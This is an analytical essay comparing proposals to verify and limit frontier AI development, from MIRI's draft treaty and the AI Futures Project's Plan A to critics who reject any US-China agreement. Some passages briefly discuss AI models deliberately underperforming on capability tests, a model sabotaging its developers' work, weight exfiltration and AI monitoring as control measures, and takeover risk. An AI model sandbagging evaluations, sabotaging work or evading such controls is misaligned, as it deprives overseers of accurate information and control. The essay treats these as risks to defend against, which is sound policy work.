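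Researchers who study verification more broadly tend to take a middle position. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) found that states could check some agreements with existing hardware, but that others would need major investment. The researchers thought rules for AI in data centers could become verifiable within a few years. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by Chinese and Western scholars, concluded that available methods vary in maturity and that finding ones both countries accept will take more research and testing.

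### Limits that one country could set alone

A government can limit its own companies without a rival's permission. The AI Futures Project wrote in August 2026 that the US government could, with essentially no further preparation, require US companies to slow down. It argued that this would also slow Chinese firms, which copy American models and methods. It proposed four options to try roughly in order, using either the second or the third but not both.

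The simplest limit is a pause on improving the most capable models, including those that companies use internally. The government could require companies to use their computing power only to serve outside customers and to leave any spare chips idle. The pause would last until better rules were ready. Companies could partly evade it by generating training data in advance, and their engineers could keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply.

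The next option would let some training resume. Companies would have to use at least a set share of their computing power, such as 70%, to serve customers, and at least another share, such as 25%, for safety research whose code and results they publish. They could use the remaining 5% to make models more capable. Publication matters because a regulator would struggle to tell safety research from other research. A company that used its safety share to improve its models would have to pay for work and then share the results with its competitors. The safety share could start at about 5% and rise once auditors were satisfied that the rule was working. Companies would also have to promise not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from others, since either could turn serving customers into a source of training data.

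A limit set only as a share of a company's chips rises as the company adds chips. With a million H100-equivalents, a company could use 50,000 for its own research. At half their rated speed, these could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, nearly 200 times the ceiling in the draft treaty. For this reason, the AI Futures Project wants the government to measure models' capabilities regularly and adjust the shares. Companies might make their models underperform on the tests, but auditors could check for this by giving the models extra training on the tested skills.

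Alternatively, the government could restrict which models companies can use for AI research, for example to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. The rule would have the most effect when progress was fastest, because a nine-month-old model would then be furthest behind. The public would also tend to get new models before companies could use them to build the next ones. One reader of the AI Futures Project objected that it would be hard to define when training ends, and that capabilities could build up without real-world evidence of how well the models behave.

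The last option is a cap on risk. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would set a ceiling, such as 1% a month. The AI Futures Project calls this level enormously high. If three companies each ran that risk, their combined risk would reach about 40% in 17 months. The project chose 1% for a scenario in which racing at full speed carries a 75% risk and the United States wants to stay ahead of China. Under such a ceiling, companies could move quickly when they had good evidence of safety, and would have a strong reason to withdraw a model they caught sabotaging their work.

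The order depends on how much auditors would need to know. During a pause, they only have to confirm that chips are used solely to serve customers. Minimum shares require them to measure several uses and check what companies publish. A limit on older models requires them to decide which uses count as AI research. A risk ceiling requires competent assessors, a credible way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and protection from political and commercial pressure. The AI Futures Project thinks a risk ceiling would be the best rule if governments ran it well, but also the easiest for an incompetent or malicious government to misuse.

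The group's members disagree about whether a severe slowdown should begin now, but they are confident that one should begin by the time AI can fully automate coding, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. All of them support starting moderate trials immediately, such as a safety share of 5% to 20%.

### What early limits would cost

Legal authority may take longer to arrange than the audits. One of the AI Futures Project's readers argued that no US statute mentions training runs or the allocation of computing power, and that a new law and its regulations would take four to six years. Another replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days and that the executive branch was already telling AI companies what to do. The improvised controls of 2026 suggest that the second reader is right about speed, but companies could go to court to challenge a rule with a weak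 legal basis.

Auditors would need legal backing too. Another reader noted that METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, has employee-level access at Anthropic only because the company allows it. A company could cooperate while the findings were harmless, then withdraw access when an audit threatened its plans. Bank examiners, by contrast, have a legal right to enter. Drafting a law that gives AI auditors a similar right requires no engineering and may be the most urgent preparation.

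Supporters of early limits accept that simple rules have serious downsides. A pause would block useful improvements along with dangerous ones, and the downsides could be much greater for an international pause than for a domestic one. The AI Futures Project thinks that if the United States and China had made no preparations, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time, because neither could quickly establish what the other's chips were doing. It would prefer to have hardware ready, such as network taps that monitor the data passing between chips. Choussat and Khoja expect human inspectors to manage without such equipment. They disagree largely about how well a government could deceive inspectors inside its own data centers, which nobody has tested.

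Simple rules can also miss covert development. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that it would not be enough to check only a model's total training compute, or the split between training and inference. Early rules can be hard to replace. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on California's AI law, warns that acting too soon may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting leaves society exposed to serious risks.

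During a long international slowdown, companies may keep accumulating chips that they are not allowed to use for research. If the agreement then broke down, they could start using them all at once, and AI might advance faster than it would have without the limit. The AI Futures Project would guard against this with an arrangement called mutually assured compute destruction, which it thinks a purely domestic limit would need less.

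## Tightening limits in stages as monitoring improves

Other proposals would develop monitoring and limits together, and two are detailed enough to examine step by step. The draft agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025 includes a possible path from voluntary declarations to a ban on large training runs. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026 known as Plan A, would put almost all AI chips under joint US–Chinese inspection, then let AI improve at an agreed pace until it matched the best human minds.

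### Six stages toward a ban

Scher and colleagues, who wrote the draft agreement, do not expect governments to sign it as things stand. An appendix describes one way the United States and China might get there:

1. The two heads of state declare that they will avoid certain uses of AI, and that neither will be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids. Each country starts tracking chips and AI research, declares some of what it finds, and begins research on verification.
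2. Officials set up secure lines of communication. Once a year, each government confidentially tells the other what its most consequential AI systems can do, what hardware they run on and where its data centers are. Each also gives notice of training runs above an agreed size.
3. The governments negotiate the ban and test a protocol for checking how chips are used.
4. The agreement takes effect, with its training ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, its monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP and its limit of 16 H100-equivalents for unmonitored clusters.
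5. The world uses the time to work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous. One of these is alignment, the task of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.
6. Governments put the solutions into practice and allow superintelligence under continuing safeguards.

Scher and colleagues call this "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation". The stages have no dates, and neither country has to pass a test before moving to the next stage. Progress would depend mostly on politics. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft suggests governments might act quickly after an alarming crisis or near miss, a surge of public support for regulation, or growing appreciation of the dangers among policymakers.

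The path is also less gradual than its six stages might suggest, because the first three include no cap on training and the fourth imposes the whole limit at once. The incident channel and the statement on military AI that the United States and China agreed to in 2026 resemble the early stages, but telling each other where their data centers are would be a much bigger step.

Scher and colleagues would prefer not to wait. They warn that delay makes an agreement harder to verify, because chips spread to more places and governments may start building large secret data centers, which probably did not exist in 2025. Delay also gives inspectors more to check. If no existing model is dangerous to run, inspectors only need to check that nobody is training a new one. Once models can do much of the work of AI research, inspectors must also check how people use finished models, which is much harder.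 In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think models had obviously reached this point. By May 2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code, so a protocol that only distinguishes training from ordinary use may already be inadequate.

The stages are therefore a compromise. They let governments start work before they are willing to accept a ban, but the work gets harder the longer the early stages last.

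Once the agreement was in force, the draft would require owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. At first, verification would depend on inspectors with continuous access to each site. As better monitoring devices became available, owners could use their chips for more purposes with fewer inspections. Companies and governments would therefore have a reason to help improve monitoring. During the first three stages, however, a government that dislikes the ban has the opposite incentive, because finishing the verification protocol brings the ban closer.

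### Registering the largest clusters first

The training ceiling would apply as soon as the agreement took effect, but inspectors would need time to find all the chips. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with the largest clusters. The table gives their deadline for each cluster and the time that cluster would need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at full rated speed. The last column is the deadline divided by that time.

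| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Registration deadline | Training possible by the deadline, as a multiple of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 days | Day 1 | 8.5 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 731 days | Year 2 | 1.0 |

Under the timetable, a cluster of 10,000, 1,000 or 100 chips would come under monitoring shortly before it could complete a prohibited run, and a cluster of 16 at about the time it could. A single chip would need 32 years to reach the ceiling, and its owner would never have to register it.

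The 100,000-chip cluster is the exception, because it could reach the ceiling in less than three hours and do more than eight times the permitted amount of training by the end of the first day. But a site of this size is the hardest to hide. Inspectors and domestic officials would go to the major data centers on the first day, supported by aerial surveillance, to stop anyone from removing chips. Scher and colleagues also expect governments to be monitoring the location of clusters above 1,000 chips before the agreement takes effect. The timetable would fail if governments had not done this monitoring before the limits began on "Day 1".

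A less obvious gap affects medium-sized clusters, because the registration deadlines are short enough only for the smallest cluster in each size range. A company with 9,000 chips would have until day 10 to register them but could reach the training ceiling in 1.3 days. By the deadline, it could have done nearly eight times the permitted training, almost as much as the 100,000-chip cluster, and its site would be easier to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centers with as few as about 10,000 chips, but are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Negotiators could close much of this gap by requiring every cluster above 1,000 chips to register on the first day, since governments should already know where most of them are.

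The main text of the agreement sets a different deadline. Article V gives countries 120 days to find, list and consolidate every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. In that time, a cluster of 10,000 chips could do about 100 times the permitted training, while a cluster of 16 could do about a sixth of it. The 120-day rule is far too slow for large clusters and stricter than necessary for the smallest ones. The commentary on the article suggests a third schedule, which allows ten days for clusters above 100,000 chips and another 30 days for those above 10,000. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses, but a real treaty would need a single timetable.

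Registering clusters in stages also gives cheats more time. An owner of 500 chips who knows the deadline is day 100 could spend three months moving them or splitting them up, although the draft forbids this. But most AI chips are in a small number of large facilities, so a staged approach could let inspectors account for most of the world's AI computing power within days.

The remaining chips could still matter. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 of them at one site could reach the ceiling in under three hours. As long as the chips stayed in small groups, inspectors would learn little from satellite images and electricity use, and would have to rely on sales records, informants and whistleblowers.

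### Either side can block an inspection

Inspectors would have continuous access to declared sites. To look anywhere else, they would need a challenge inspection, which a country requests because of a suspicion. Under the draft, the inspected country must let them in within 24 hours. Each country would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year, by teams that both sides had approved.

However, an Executive Council would first have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory. The procedure might work well when both suspected a smaller country, but it would be weakest when they suspected each other.

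Scher and colleagues modeled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but with the opposite default. Under that treaty, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it.

Under the draft, a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so a disagreement stops the run. But a disagreement also stops a challenge inspection, and it can prevent the council from tightening the limits. The head of the agreement's technical body could lower a training threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The threshold would probably have to fall from time to time because algorithms keep improving, and either country could prevent this.

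The draft gives a suspicious government other ways to learn what its rival is doing. The United States and China would each use satellites and other intelligence sources, and the technical body would have to give both of them everything it learned. Whistleblowers could report violations in confidence and receive asylum. These sources might reveal a large secret project, but they would often leave doubts that only a visit could settle.

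A government that believed it had credible evidence of a violation could act without the council's permission. The draft allows sanctions first and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on AI facilities. A country whose request for an inspection had failed might have to choose between leaving its suspicion unresolved and punishing a rival without having seen the site. A safer option for two nuclear-armed states would be to let each order a few inspections a year without the other's consent, with an annual cap to prevent harassment. Scher and colleagues' arrangement gives up as little national autonomy as possible, which may make it easier to negotiate, but it lets the two most important parties refuse the most important inspections.

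### How Plan A would proceed

The AI Futures Project wrote Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo as authors. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that many ambitious plans prove unworkable when someone thinks through how to carry them out, and that writing a detailed scenario helps expose the problems.

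Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarizes the steps. Its author, Scott Alexander, contributed some of the plan's text. The story begins in the late 2020s, when a series of alarming advances convinces the US government that it cannot control events while the race continues. It proposes joint regulation to China, which shares some of its fears. China is also behind, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. The two countries then take these steps:

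1. They take joint control of the supply of new chips. Chip designers and factories may sell only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries check that they comply.
2. They find the chips that already exist. Large data centers are hard to hide, and customer records help trace the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would locate 98.5% of existing chips.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centers, called whitesites, where each side's auditors can check what the other side's chips are doing.
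4. From the early 2030s, companies train more capable models in these data centers. Both countries set the same ceiling on AI capability and raise it at the same rate.
5. In the mid-2030s, they pause when AI reaches roughly the level of the top human geniuses. They use these systems to work on alignment and other problems, and go further only when they are very confident that more capable AI would be safe.

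Plan A would therefore build most of the monitoring before the shared limit starts to rise. This limit loosens until the pause, whereas the draft agreement goes from no limit to a very strict one.

Scott Alexander estimates in Astral Codex Ten that the technology for monitoring the data centers would take one to two years to prepare. He had recently recommended grants to organizations developing this technology, so he knows the work but also has some stake in its success. Harack and colleagues expected preparation to take a few years. Their scheme would require special-purpose verification hardware in data centers and a separate data center, trusted by both sides, to run checks without exposing private information. In its suggestions for further work on *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project reports that people have begun developing ways to convert existing data centers so that they can run finished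 models but not train new ones, though more work remains.

### The chips nobody finds

The estimate of 98.5% leaves 1.5% of chips unaccounted for. If the world had 10 million H100-equivalents, that would be 150,000 chips, enough to reach the draft agreement's training ceiling within hours. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their share of the total, so by that standard a search that missed 150,000 would be a failure.

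The AI Futures Project can tolerate more hidden chips because it asks how long a secret project would need to become decisive. As Astral Codex Ten reports, the group calculates that a country using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself very rapidly, and gain an overwhelming advantage. Until the pause, monitored projects would keep advancing, which would make it harder for a secret project to catch up. During the pause they would stop advancing, and a secret project would have a better chance of catching up.

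The decade of safety depends on slowing algorithmic progress as well as finding chips. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* noted that the leading company in the group's earlier scenario, AI 2027, used 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP to develop its most advanced system. By a rough calculation, a project running 150,000 H100s at 30% of their rated speed would need about 28 years to match that. But if better algorithms cut the computing required by two-thirds each year, the project could wait three years and then finish in about one more.

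The commenter also asked whether a secret project might find a completely different, more brain-like design that needed far less computing power. Someone replied that such sudden breakthroughs seem to have been rare, and that Plan A gives little reason to expect more of them. This is a reasonable argument about averages, but a single breakthrough could undermine the agreement. *Additional research for Plan A* notes that many members of the AI Futures Project team had different intuitions about secret projects while writing the plan, and that more work could greatly improve the estimates.

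Alexander gives two further reasons for moving quickly. Governments may abandon the agreement if it lasts for decades without achieving its purpose. And as chips and algorithms improve, people may eventually be able to train dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university owns. Neither country could then be sure that the other was not hiding a few machines. He expects that preventing this entirely might require authoritarian measures or a general slowdown in economic growth. Moving quickly would also require the two countries to keep developing more powerful AI while learning how to make it safe.

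### Objections to Plan A

Several critics think the plan restricts the wrong thing. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter argued that controlling large data centers would not be enough, because researchers could still discover and publish an algorithm that made superhuman AI possible on modest hardware. The commenter wanted to allow only researchers with security clearances to learn about advanced methods, with criminal penalties for spreading them. The United States and China would also each have officials and researchers permanently present in the other's laboratories.

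Plan A does nearly the opposite and makes research ideas public. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* endorses this because people could learn what is dangerous and stop doing it. Defenders in the discussion replied that Plan A includes significant measures to slow algorithmic progress, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant raised a problem with the clearance proposal, which is that if both governments learned of an extremely efficient algorithm, each could run it secretly. The critic agreed that this would be very bad, but still thought secrecy would help by delaying the discovery.

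Publishing AI research openly spreads useful ideas to secret projects, but keeping it secret hides it from anyone who might object. Openness fits better with an agreement that relies on mutual monitoring. The agreement's success would then depend heavily on whether governments could stop dangerous research before anyone published the results.

Another proposal in the same discussion was to restrict the chip supply much more tightly and put less effort into stopping algorithmic progress. Its supporter thought this could often gain 15 to 30 years, and someone replied that it was one of about five plans that could compete with Plan A. A reader of Forethought's newsletter also asked whether the agreement should slow chip production, because it was unclear how quickly a country that broke the deal could gain a decisive advantage. Fewer chips would slow a breakout, but they would also reduce the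 alignment work AI systems could do during the pause, which is one of Plan A's main promised benefits.

The most serious political objection is Friedman's argument, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, that the features most likely to attract China are also the ones most likely to make the plan unacceptable in Washington. Chinese companies would gain access to algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a position close to the frontier. But Beijing would regard a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as an attempt to contain China.

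Alexander's explanation of why China would agree supports Friedman's point, since an enforced tie appeals to the country that is behind. The United States might still accept one if its leaders believed that continuing the race would be disastrous for everyone. Plan A assumes that they reach this conclusion, so the story is more useful as a guide to what a willing government could do than as evidence that governments will be willing. The draft agreement faces the same difficulty, since Scher and colleagues list the loss of the US technological lead among its drawbacks.

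Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* responds to readers who compared chip tracking to an "Orwellian dystopia" or "global panopticon". In it, Scott Alexander recalls a Washington insider who was frustrated with technology executives for insisting that only a world dictatorship could enforce what the insider saw as an obvious regulatory framework. The comparison seems exaggerated for now, because most AI chips are in large commercial data centers and even the strict draft agreement exempts clusters below 16 H100-equivalents. But Alexander's own warning about hardware suggests that the objection could become stronger. If dangerous AI needed only a few machines, governments would have to watch far more people to keep the same level of confidence.

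Critics also question the plan's economic forecasts. In the scenario, genius-level AI systems produce triple-digit annual economic growth, and the US government pays each citizen a dividend that rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, considers the forecasts too optimistic but not crazy, and thinks the plan could still work if the economic effects were much smaller. That seems right for the monitoring arrangements, which do not depend on rapid growth. But public support might be harder to maintain if people expected enormous payments and received little. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review that largely endorses the plan's advice, describes the narrative as halfway between a science fiction story and a proposed treaty, and predicts that the real future will be harder to understand.

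### How far AI could advance before it stopped

The two plans have different conditions for moving to the next stage. Under the draft agreement, the countries advance through the early stages when they have the political will, and the ban begins when they sign. After that, what companies may do depends on the amount of training compute, which can be measured. Under Plan A, the governments would raise the ceiling as quickly as they thought safe and then stop at a certain level of capability. The dates in the scenario are forecasts, so the pause could come earlier or later than the mid-2030s.

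Scher and colleagues argue for setting a low compute limit early because a model's abilities are hard to predict before training. They warn that waiting for signs of danger risks passing a critical point. Plan A could reduce this risk by raising the ceiling in small steps and testing models after each one. The two governments would then need to agree on what the tests showed and guard against deliberate underperformance. The draft's compute ceiling avoids most of these disputes, although it would have to be lowered as algorithms improved.

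The plans also allow very different amounts of progress. The draft's ceiling is slightly below the scale at which companies trained leading models in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the ceiling. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further. Plan A would let companies continue until AI matched the best human experts in every field, and would then use large numbers of these systems.

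The draft's final limit is strict, but nothing in its first three stages restricts training, so companies could advance AI as far as they can before the governments sign. If negotiations took ten years, AI could advance further than it would under Plan A. Governments following the six stages could reduce this risk by agreeing on temporary caps in the second or third stage. Even a high cap would test the monitoring against a real rule and show whether each country was willing to give something up.

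People disagree over the final level largely because they disagree about whether AI can safely be used to solve alignment. Scher and colleagues think relying on this would be an irresponsible gamble. Early human-level systems might be impossible to control, or might not be capable enough to solve the problem quickly, and building more capable ones would increase the danger. They want development to stop before AI can automate AI research.

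Plan A would rely on keeping the systems under control even if they were not fully aligned. Astral Codex Ten describes data centers with outside connections so slow that copying a model's weights through them would take decades. Guards would search people entering and leaving for storage devices. AI systems from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behavior and refer it to humans, and security teams would constantly try to defeat the protections. Alexander thinks these precautions could work for systems at the level of top human geniuses but not for superintelligence. The pause would come too late if he overestimates the precautions, but if he is right, the draft agreement would give up many years of help from AI that people could have used safely.

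The chosen level also affects what would happen if the agreement failed. The draft requires a country to give 12 months' notice before leaving and to hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such rules are hard to enforce, as North Korea showed when it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons program despite sanctions. A country that left the draft agreement would have to restart large-scale training, giving others some time to respond. A country that abandoned Plan A during the pause, however, would already have AI systems as capable as the best human researchers and could use them to build something stronger.

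## The case against any staged agreement

Many US officials and security analysts reject the assumption, shared by all the proposals so far, that an agreement with China is worth preparing for, whatever the order of monitoring and limits. They expect an agreement to slow the United States without restraining anyone else, so they would rather keep the American lead.

White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). In September, the day after Amodei called for slower development, President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins" and that winning would help address the risks (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Later that month, just after a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump ruled out cooperating with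 China on AI because "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (Al Jazeera, 2026, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*).

The refusal leaves room for some cooperation. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that a senior State Department official saw possible benefits in coordinating with allies on such harms. The United States also held its first AI dialogue with China while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). But talking about incidents doesn't commit either government to preparing for limits.

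### Five obstacles to Anthropic's proposal

Some of the critics' premises come from people who want an agreement. In a June piece for the Council on Foreign Relations, Gordon Goldstein, a writer on technology and international security, analyzed Anthropic's proposal for a verified slowdown. He listed four obstacles that he thought Anthropic had acknowledged: time is short, training runs are easy to hide, verification would have to cover every developer in the global race, and chip designers and manufacturers would have to take part.

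Gordon Goldstein considers a global pause unachievable without China, an obstacle he thinks Anthropic missed. The company never mentions the country. He suspects that China is interested in safeguards largely because it wants to reduce the American advantage.

This is mostly a fair reading, but the line he quotes about chips comes from Anthropic's description of a future in which AI builds its own successors, and isn't an admission about how hard it would be to pause. Anthropic also warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let "the least cautious actors" catch up, so it had not ignored foreign rivals, but it did not explain why Beijing would agree. Gordon Goldstein nevertheless favors a collective effort, even if it is unlikely to succeed.

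Chinese commentators objected to Amodei's September essay, which asked Washington to withhold advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times, 2026, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*). Chinese experts told Qi (2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*) that Americans who want to slow down and Americans who refuse to are both trying to contain China. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) adds that the companies asking for restraint were still buying computing power, building new models and preparing to sell shares.

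These critics object to a slowdown designed in the United States, not to international rules as such. An expert quoted in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) called cooperation the only path forward because even the winner of an AI race could not escape the risks. China is open to oversight within a UN framework, according to *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026). State-backed newspapers are a better guide to Beijing's public position than to what its negotiators would accept, but the people who reject agreement outright are mainly American.

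### Can anyone count AI?

The fullest argument for rejection is Dodge and Hochberg's *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026). Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded four semiconductor companies. They think arms control works, if at all, by counting weapons and capping the number. But one AI model could help a lawyer, a scammer and a biologist in a day without changing the inventory an inspector sees. States compete for computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity, and Dodge and Hochberg believe none of these is suited to inspections or ceilings.

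The LessWrong post *Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen* (2026) similarly argues that a state can hardly hide even an underground nuclear test, whereas a better algorithm leaves no physical trace and a large training run may look like ordinary cloud computing.

This is a strong argument against rules about how people use models. It is weaker against a cap on training compute, because inspectors would only need to know how many chips ran, for how long, and whether they were training a model. Supporters of caps admit that better algorithms remain a problem.

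Dodge and Hochberg's alternative also depends on tracking hardware. They want strict controls on chips, cloud access to them, and "the chips already in the wild". If governments cannot find chips in foreign data centers, those controls will fail too. They could answer that a leaky embargo still slows a rival, whereas a treaty that one side evades slows only the side that obeys it. This is reasonable, but it shifts the argument from whether anyone can count chips to whether China would comply.

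### Negotiating with a moving target

Treaties take years to negotiate, and AI changes so quickly that rules written for the models available at the start of talks could easily be wrong for those available at the end. Anthropic reports that the length of tasks its models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would double six times during a two-year negotiation, a 64-fold increase. If a model could handle 12-hour tasks when talks began, its successor could handle tasks of about 770 hours when they ended, which is more than four months of full-time work.

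A staged agreement may already be too late to prevent some dangers. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion article in the Washington Free Beacon, points out that Chinese hackers have attacked Taiwanese government websites with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Governments cannot recall such a model by treaty, although they could still limit the training of stronger ones.

The economist Samuel Hammond draws the opposite conclusion from rapid progress. In a post reproduced in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he predicts that once AI can do all the work of AI research, capabilities could jump as much every 24 hours as they recently did in three to six months. He wants developers to be able to put "buffers" between these jumps so that safety research and computer security can catch up. Hammond would start with an agreement among US companies, with narrow exemptions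 from antitrust law, and deal with China afterwards.

Fast progress is therefore a good reason to distrust a treaty with fixed thresholds and slow amendments, but it also leaves less time to improvise without a treaty. thezvi thinks much of the wider dispute is about forecasts. Opponents of pacing tend to expect progress that is fast by historical standards, while many supporters expect something far faster. OpenAI's Dean Ball, who signed the employees' statement, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still faster than today's.

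### Whom would a treaty bind?

Dodge and Hochberg believe China would welcome an agreement because it could break one. American companies would mostly obey, since US courts and agencies enforce treaty obligations at home. The Chinese Communist Party could sign the same text and make sure Chinese companies ignored it. China would also gain from slowing everyone else down, because it is behind in advanced models and the hardware to run them.

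A treaty might also fail because of how China governs itself. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on the country's experience in areas such as technology regulation to argue that treaty mechanisms might not work in China.

Supporters of verification can reply that unequal courts are a reason to rely on inspectors. The Australian Institute of International Affairs article *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* doubts that Washington would accept a freeze it could not confirm Beijing was honoring. Building verification first is meant to solve this problem. It does less to address the article's other doubt, whether Beijing would pause while American firms held a lead.

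Dodge and Hochberg's example of the Versailles Treaty is harder to answer. Other governments knew that Germany was violating the treaty's limits after the First World War but lacked the will to enforce them, so better monitoring would not have helped. An agreement on AI would also need a penalty that governments were willing to impose, and the drafts discussed above are weakest where the violator is a nuclear power.

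Aaron Scher, lead author of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, argues in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that cheating on an AI agreement would be less attractive than cheating on a nuclear one, because a nuclear arsenal gives its owner an advantage, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner along with everyone else. That risk would deter only leaders who believed in it, and even they could benefit from secretly building systems that fell short of superintelligence.

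### Fear of the monitor

Another objection, that an agreement would centralize too much power, would apply even if every state complied. Kratsios warned that people who invoke safety to justify centralized management increase the danger of AI being used for "tyrannical control". In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’* Kahn (2026) reports that Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, said Amodei considers frontier AI too powerful to distribute, while "we believe it is too powerful to centralize". Sacks compared an AI regulator to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licenses. An international body raises a more serious worry than delay. If officials could see every large cluster and stop any large training run, they could decide which companies were allowed to compete, and a government that influenced them could use that power against its opponents.

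Hammond replies that people have long accepted a common authority to stop them from violating one another's freedom. He thinks an uncontrolled race could also concentrate power or destabilize society. Kahn notes that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. But a city's food inspectors have far less power than a body that controls access to a strategic technology, so the comparison proves little.

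A better reply is that governments can exercise such power without any treaty. In June, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as export-controlled. Dodge and Hochberg complain that the order was "very vague" and did not make clear whether it covered the models, their use or both. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks. An agreement with published thresholds might leave officials less discretion. But Americans can challenge a domestic order in court or vote out the government that issued it, and an international body would be much harder to remove.

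### Why critics would not even prepare

In their statement, the employees asked only for tools, and thezvi complains that many opponents ignored the difference between preparing to slow down and slowing down. Most of the objections above do concern limits, but Dodge and Hochberg also argue against preparation, on the grounds that cooperation can spread the technology it is supposed to control.

Dodge and Hochberg's precedent is Atoms for Peace, which President Dwight Eisenhower proposed in 1953 to share nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful purposes. Some of the technology and trained people ended up in weapons programs. Dodge and Hochberg fear the same will happen with the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in July 2025. They expect China to use it to obtain technology, delay the leader in AI and write the rules.

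However, Atoms for Peace set out to share nuclear technology, while a verification project could share much less. Engineers from two countries could design a way to count chips without teaching each other how to train a better model. Whole-lab inspection would carry a greater risk of revealing that knowledge. The precedent therefore supports being careful about which tools to build together, but only weakly supports building none.

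### How long would a lead have to last?

Opponents of an agreement have two main ideas for keeping ahead. Dodge and Hochberg would deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as much of the AI supply chain as possible, including chips, cloud access, software and skilled people, while the United States and its allies advanced as fast as they could. They cite estimates that the West's control of key technologies has a "half-life" of five to ten years, and think strict enforcement could achieve ten. The works they cite date from 2022 to 2024, so a five-year half-life would end between 2027 and 2029.

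They admit that current enforcement is poor. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. A Reuters review of more than 50 Chinese tender documents found at least 11 organizations seeking restricted chips through cloud services.

Sacks emphasizes speed. According to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he said in June that "we're only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts". When the Chinese model Kimi K3 performed well in July, Sacks treated it as further proof that America could not risk slowing down, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Marcus, in *An open letter to David Sacks*, agrees that China is closing the gap but denies that American regulation is the cause. He seems right about regulation in that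 period, since even the federal testing framework Trump had just introduced was voluntary.

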